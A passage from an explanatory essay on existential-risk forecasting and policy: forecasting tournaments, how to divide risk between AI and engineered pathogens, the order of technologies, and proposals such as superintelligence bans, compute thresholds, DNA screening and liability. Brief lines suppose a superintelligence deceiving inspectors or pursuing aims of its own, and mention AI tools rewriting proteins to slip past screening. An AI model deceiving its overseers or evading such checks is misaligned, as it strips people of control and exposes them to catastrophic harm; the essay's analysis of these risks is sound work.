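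Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters also predict the other participants' answers and earn more the closer they come. If everyone expects the others to think carefully about the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to do the same.

People who scored well this way tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five AI experts in the top fifth of their group put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. The scores may therefore partly reflect how familiar people were with each other's views.

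Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since no result would embarrass them for decades. The format may also have contributed. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* recalled hasty notes from mostly anonymous teammates and replies that took more than a week. One commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

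The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Karger said that the participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but the best one they found would have closed the gap by only about one percentage point.

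The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed much less about the distant future. The concerned group put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30% when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population. Many of the sceptics evidently thought AI was dangerous but expected the danger to come later.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. We wouldn't expect that pattern if people disagreed only about which technology is most dangerous. Karger suspects that some people think the world is more fragile, or trust regulators less. The institutions view is largely about how fragile the world is and how far regulators can be trusted.

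By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the shorter-term forecasts. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On a test of mathematics problems, for example, experts had put the chance of the result AI achieved at 21.4%, and superforecasters had put it at 9.3%. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The experts' better record on AI is a reason to listen to them about how fast it will improve, but it doesn't show that they are right about the risk of extinction.

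### One disaster with two causes

Even perfectly accurate forecasters would have trouble dividing the risk between AI and other technologies. Suppose the total risk of extinction this century is 10 percentage points:

- 3 points come from pathogens that people make without AI.
- 4 points come from pathogens that people or machines design with AI.
- 3 points come from AI by other means.

Removing AI would avert 7 of the 10 points of risk, leaving only the 3 from pathogens made without AI. Removing the technology for making pathogens would also avert 7, leaving only the 3 from AI by other means. The two reductions add up to 14 points, which is more than the total risk.

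The sum is too high because it counts the 4 points from AI-designed pathogens twice. Those disasters need both technologies, so removing either one prevents them. AI and pathogens are each involved in 70% of the danger, and each accounts for 30% without the other. Someone who holds the intelligence view can truthfully cite 70% for AI and 30% for pathogens without AI, while someone who focuses on specific technologies can just as truthfully cite the reverse. Splitting the shared points equally would correct the total but give each technology 5 points, even though removing either one would avert 7.

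The effect of removing either AI or pathogen technology also depends on what people would do instead. If half the risk from AI-designed pathogens came from attackers who would switch to another weapon, removing pathogen technology would avert only 5 points. If half came from groups that would otherwise recruit a trained virologist, removing AI would avert only 5. Supporters of the two views could agree on every number in the list and still disagree about what would help, because supporters of the intelligence view expect many attackers to switch weapons, while supporters of the technology view expect determined attackers to manage without AI.

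The published estimates have the same problem. The tournament's participants mentioned bioweapons and nuclear weapons when explaining how AI might cause extinction, so some of the risk they assigned to AI was also pathogen or nuclear risk. In the 2026 survey, experts who attributed a large share of the danger to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every other route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave AI a smaller share thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. The two groups may have disagreed as much about which risks to count as AI risk as about what will happen.

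Dividing AI itself into separate risks runs into the same difficulty. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the surveyed experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for each of 24 risks. Those figures add up to more than 120%, so they can't be shares of one total.

### Risks and risk factors

Ord distinguished an existential risk, such as an engineered pandemic, from a risk factor, which makes existential catastrophe more likely but may not cause one directly. He measured a factor's contribution by comparing the current total existential risk with what it would be if the factor were as low as possible.

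Ord's main example was war between great powers. Such a war might not kill everyone, but it could lead countries to build worse weapons and stop cooperating against other dangers. He thought great-power war contributed more than one percentage point to existential risk over the century, over ten times his estimate for nuclear war. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar example, in which a major war prompts a crash programme to improve AI and the AI then makes engineered pathogens more likely. Forecasters could attribute the resulting deaths to war, AI or biology.

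In the example with 10 points, AI raises the risk from pathogens from 3 points to 7, so as a risk factor it multiplies that risk by about 2.3. AI also adds 3 points by other means, which makes it a risk in its own right. Describing AI this way makes the overlap visible, because nobody expects the contributions of risk factors to add up to the total, but it doesn't change the danger or how much of it removing AI would avert.

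Institutions are harder to fit into a list of causes because they affect risk indirectly. Suppose weak institutions double every risk in the example. Strengthening them would then cut the total from 10 points to 5, although a table of technologies would have no row for institutions. Removing AI after that reform would avert 3.5 points instead of 7. The two measures together would therefore avert 8.5 points, not 12, and the share credited to each would depend on which came first.

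The doubling is an invented figure, and nobody knows the real multiplier. Someone who thinks it is large has a good reason to start with institutions, because better institutions would reduce several dangers at once, including some that nobody has thought of. But the multiplier may differ greatly between technologies. For example, good inspectors might prevent most laboratory accidents but do little to stop a superintelligence that could deceive them.

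### What the forecasts can support

Forecasters can start from past cases when estimating the risk of natural pandemics, but they have no past cases of human extinction to count. The forecasting team Samotsvety (2024) listed four large natural pandemics in the past hundred years, which implies about a 34% chance of another within ten years, and settled on 22%.

Nobody can score the forecasts properly either. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to check them. Survival to 2100 would hardly show which group was right, because it has a 99% chance if the superforecasters' 1% is right and a 94% chance if the experts' 6% is right.

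People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds, such as one in a million, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. Even a much smaller effect could matter more than the difference between those two groups' estimates.

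Risk estimates may also follow from the views they are used to test. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* mentions one AI researcher who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99% and another who believes it is effectively zero. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the survey found that experts who see AI as a controllable tool give low estimates, while those who see it as an uncontrollable agent give high ones. Using these estimates to show which view is right would be circular.

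Karger defends forecasting by arguing that people can't avoid it. A legislator who holds a hearing about extinction has already assumed that the risk is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. Writing the number down lets others see where they disagree and follow how opinion changes, much as central banks track inflation expectations. He accepts that both groups might be wrong in the same direction, and he doesn't claim that the truth lies between them.

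He suggests trying both groups' figures and seeing whether the decision changes. In a world of eight billion people, a measure that halved the risk of extinction from AI would save about 120 million lives on average using the experts' 3%, and about 15 million using the superforecasters' 0.38%. A cheap measure would be worth taking under either estimate. But when the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster science does more good than harm, his results depended heavily on which group he believed.

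Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, answer the supposed "killer objection" that long-range predictions soon become no better than chance. They reply that forecasters needn't see decades ahead to be useful. Forecasters who notice early warnings and quickly change their minds could help governments act in time, and the paper argues that even modest improvements in forecasting over one to five years would save many lives on average. This is a good argument for forecasting the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, but it does much less to justify the most often quoted estimates, which are for 2100.

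They also want forecasters to judge how much particular policies would reduce the risk. These judgements would be just as hard to check, but they would avoid the problem of the 4 shared points, because a forecaster can estimate what DNA screening would prevent without deciding whether to attribute the disaster to AI or to biology.

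## What each view would have people do first

People who disagree about the source of the danger also disagree about what to do first. The order matters because dealing with one danger can make another easier or harder to survive.

Yudkowsky (2008) considered whether people should hope for superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology first, if both are coming. He thought the choice should depend on whether surviving one would help people survive the other, not on which is more dangerous. He wanted safe AI first because he expected it to help with nanotechnology, but not the reverse.

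### AI first or nanotechnology first

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity when it arrives and nanotechnology has a 10% chance. Suppose also that if people survive superintelligence, it removes the danger from nanotechnology completely. If AI comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is

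1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

On these figures, people should face the more dangerous technology first.

Putting nanotechnology first becomes the better order if delaying AI makes it much safer. If researchers used the extra years to halve AI's risk to 10%, the total risk would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. The delay is worthwhile only if it brings AI's risk below about 11%. Yudkowsky expected the opposite effect, because nanotechnology would produce enormously powerful computers, which make AI easier to build but no easier to make safe. If that raised AI's risk to 30%, the total would be 37%.

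It is also doubtful that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress could itself bring new weapons. If nanotechnology remained just as dangerous after humanity survived AI, the total risk would be 28% whichever came first. If surviving AI halved the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk would be 24% with AI first.

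### Why Yudkowsky now wants a halt

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared plans by how many people had to cooperate. A single well-funded project might be able to build a safe AI. Slowing a technology down would require a majority to cooperate, and stopping it would tend to require everyone, a level of cooperation he considered impossible. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offered would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce.

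By March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for an international treaty to halt AI development. His TIME article, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, ends by demanding a shutdown. MIRI (2024) gives two reasons for its own turn towards an international halt. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

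Yudkowsky still thought the same technology was the most dangerous, but he had become much more pessimistic about making AI safe and slightly less pessimistic about stopping it. By the same arithmetic, if AI's risk is 90%, the total risk is 90% with AI first and 91% with nanotechnology first. But if the delay halved AI's risk, the total with nanotechnology first would fall to about 50%. When AI's risk is that high, a delay is worth a great deal even if it exposes people to another danger for longer.

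According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares now think people should make themselves more intelligent before they try to align a superintelligence. In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that this could happen in time. He compared it to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which he argued would be harder than building the 747.

### Limits on general AI

People who fear intelligence itself want to limit how capable general AI becomes, whatever its makers intend to use it for. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. By mid-2026 the statement had more than 71,000 signatures. The institute lists eight Nobel laureates among the signatories, along with Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and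 Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence includes no plan for enforcing it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi takes it to mean roughly that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He sees value in establishing that many people agree on this, even without a specific policy.

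*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted by a group at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the computing used to train AI. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some existing models took more than the upper limit to train, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using such models but couldn't train new ones on that scale. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

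A limit on computing alone becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer wouldn't have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments don't yet have the political will for any of the draft's measures.

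In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) reports that the pause would cover systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the bill was still in committee, and Trump has resisted calls for more regulation. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would prohibit superintelligence and require the government to seek an international ban.

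The American bill's definition of superintelligence combines two views. It covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system could meet the second condition by being extremely good at a few dangerous things.

### Screening DNA and leaving mirror life alone

For people who fear particular technologies, it makes more sense to block the steps that a dangerous project can't avoid. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most people would have to order it. In synthesis screening, the supplier compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is.

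Many large suppliers screen orders, but their screening has had serious gaps. In a test approved by the FBI, Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. The group reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them. In 2025, scientists at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. Suppliers updated the software, but it still missed about 3% of the versions most likely to work.

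Rules have also left gaps. An American framework from 2024 required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers without federal funding. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A law that covered every supplier and every customer would do more, because a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier. Even such a law wouldn't stop someone making DNA with a machine at home, unless the machine also screened what it made.

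Restraint on mirror life is a simpler request, since scientists and funders would only have to refrain from starting. Yudkowsky thought this kind of unanimous halt impossible, but the circumstances are unusually favourable. No company makes money from mirror bacteria, few laboratories could attempt to create them, and nobody is close to succeeding. AI companies, by contrast, would have to give up products that already earn billions.

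### Resilience, liability and accident investigation

The institutions view favours measures that would help against many hazards, including ones nobody has foreseen. Some of these measures make society more resilient. For example, governments can stockpile protective masks, pay factories to stay ready to make vaccines, and encourage farmers to grow a wider range of crops. Stored food would help people through either a nuclear winter or a crop disease, so nobody has to predict which will come.

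Aguirre would hold developers strictly liable for harm caused by AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They would have to pay for the harm even if the victim couldn't prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from lawsuits, which would give companies a reason to choose those systems.

But liability is weakest against the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The average cost to the world is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the average cost to its owners is $1 billion. Nobody could sue after human extinction. Courts or insurers could partly correct this weakness by making companies pay heavily for near misses.

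Near misses are also the main reason for accident investigation. American transport investigators are independent of the agency that regulates airlines, and they look for causes rather than decide who is liable. AI has no permanent body with similar powers. Such a body might have examined the Hugging Face breach before OpenAI resumed its testing. California's 2025 law on advanced AI does, though, require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

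The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on voluntary action. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models, set up a team to oversee the monitoring, let outsiders assess their practices and have a board committee receive the reports. These promises don't appear to go much further than earlier ones. A promise to meet regularly and set common safety standards may matter more, because antitrust law can make it risky for competitors to agree to slow down. A lawsuit already accuses four of the signatories of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and improve them more slowly. For someone who holds the institutions view, antitrust law is a good example of a law that protects customers in ordinary markets but makes it harder for companies to be cautious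 together.

### Protective technology first

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks also proposed a policy called differential technological development. Governments and funders would try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people against other technologies. They wouldn't need to stop anything permanently, because the order in which technologies arrive matters. An outbreak detector could save millions of lives if it arrives five years before an engineered virus, but five years after, the virus may already have killed almost everyone.

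This policy applies Yudkowsky's question about order to every technology, and people can support it for different reasons. Someone who fears pathogens can work on vaccines before scientists learn to make worse viruses. Someone who fears superintelligence can work on alignment before companies build more capable AI. Both may find it hard to tell which research is protective, since the same knowledge of viruses can help people make vaccines or weapons.

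Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more optimistic version of the argument in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called for defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which means building technologies that favour defence over attack, such as cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and more secure software. He preferred defences that people could use without giving a central authority much more power, partly because he feared what it might do. Defensive acceleration therefore appeals to people who fear particular weapons and to people who distrust the institutions that would police them.

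Building defences offers less to anyone who expects a hostile superintelligence soon. Scher and colleagues argue that AI will probably help produce at least one catastrophic technology that nobody can defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have an advantage at first. For example, an AI could find a flaw in hospital software long before every hospital had fixed it.

Buterin wrote in January 2025 that if superintelligence might be only a few years away, people would need something faster than better defences. He suggested making companies and users liable for harm from AI. If that wasn't enough, governments could be ready to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Large AI computers would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar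 "Compute Pause Button". Both pause plans bring back some of the central control that Buterin had hoped to avoid, though his would pause all such computers at once and couldn't single out one owner.

### How current rules mix the approaches

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Regulators can also apply this label to a model below that threshold because of its abilities or number of users. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

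A computing threshold is convenient because a developer can calculate the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until there is something to test. The threshold doesn't specify what to test for, but the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Models are thus selected by computing, a rough measure of general ability, and then examined for specific dangers. Because the list includes loss of control, the code also covers the main fear of people who hold the intelligence view.

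The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break them a year later. The code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but developers who crossed it would have to stop, whereas in Europe they have to do more testing and paperwork.

A single computing threshold can miss specialised systems. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training for most models, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A system such as Evo could therefore have to be reported at a thousandth of the computing. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

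OpenAI's safety framework, like the European code, rates particular dangers separately. The company's leaders now say they want limits on intelligence as well. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They also said that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold, under shared standards that wouldn't put cautious companies at a disadvantage.

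On the same day, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. Both delays are short compared with the years it can take to negotiate a treaty or build a vaccine factory.

### Where the views agree and conflict

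DNA screening is useful under every view. People who fear superintelligence expect it to find another way to cause harm, but screening would still hinder a human group with an AI adviser, and it costs little compared with halting AI. Reporting accidents and protecting models from theft should also have wide support. A stolen model is dangerous whether the thief wants to make a virus with it or the model has aims of its own.

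The views conflict over whether to build more advanced AI to defend against pathogens. Suppose engineered pathogens carry a 4% risk of extinction, and a new general AI would cut that to 1%. Building it reduces the total risk only if the AI adds less than about three percentage points. Someone who thinks people can easily control AI will want to start at once, while someone who thinks it would add 20 points will refuse, even if the two agree about the risk from pathogens.

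Specialised AI seems to be only a partial compromise between the two views. A system that designs vaccines doesn't need to plan or persuade anyone. Scher and colleagues would allow AI for particular applications, and Aguirre wants more specialised AI. But these exemptions could include biological design tools such as Evo, and people who fear pathogens would want to control who uses such tools and what data they are trained on.

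Enforcement causes another conflict, because monitoring chips and tracking AI researchers would give governments new powers that people who distrust institutions may fear as much as the technology. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a strong reply to someone who thinks superintelligence is near, but a weak one to someone who thinks it is decades away, because the surveillance would start now.

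People who want to restrain AI also disagree about whether slowing down is enough. Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only slowing progress toward superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is true if people waste the extra time, but if they used it to make AI safer, a delay could reduce the risk without a permanent ban, as in the nanotechnology example. A delay would also give governments time to prepare for pathogens and other dangers that a ban on superintelligence would leave in place.
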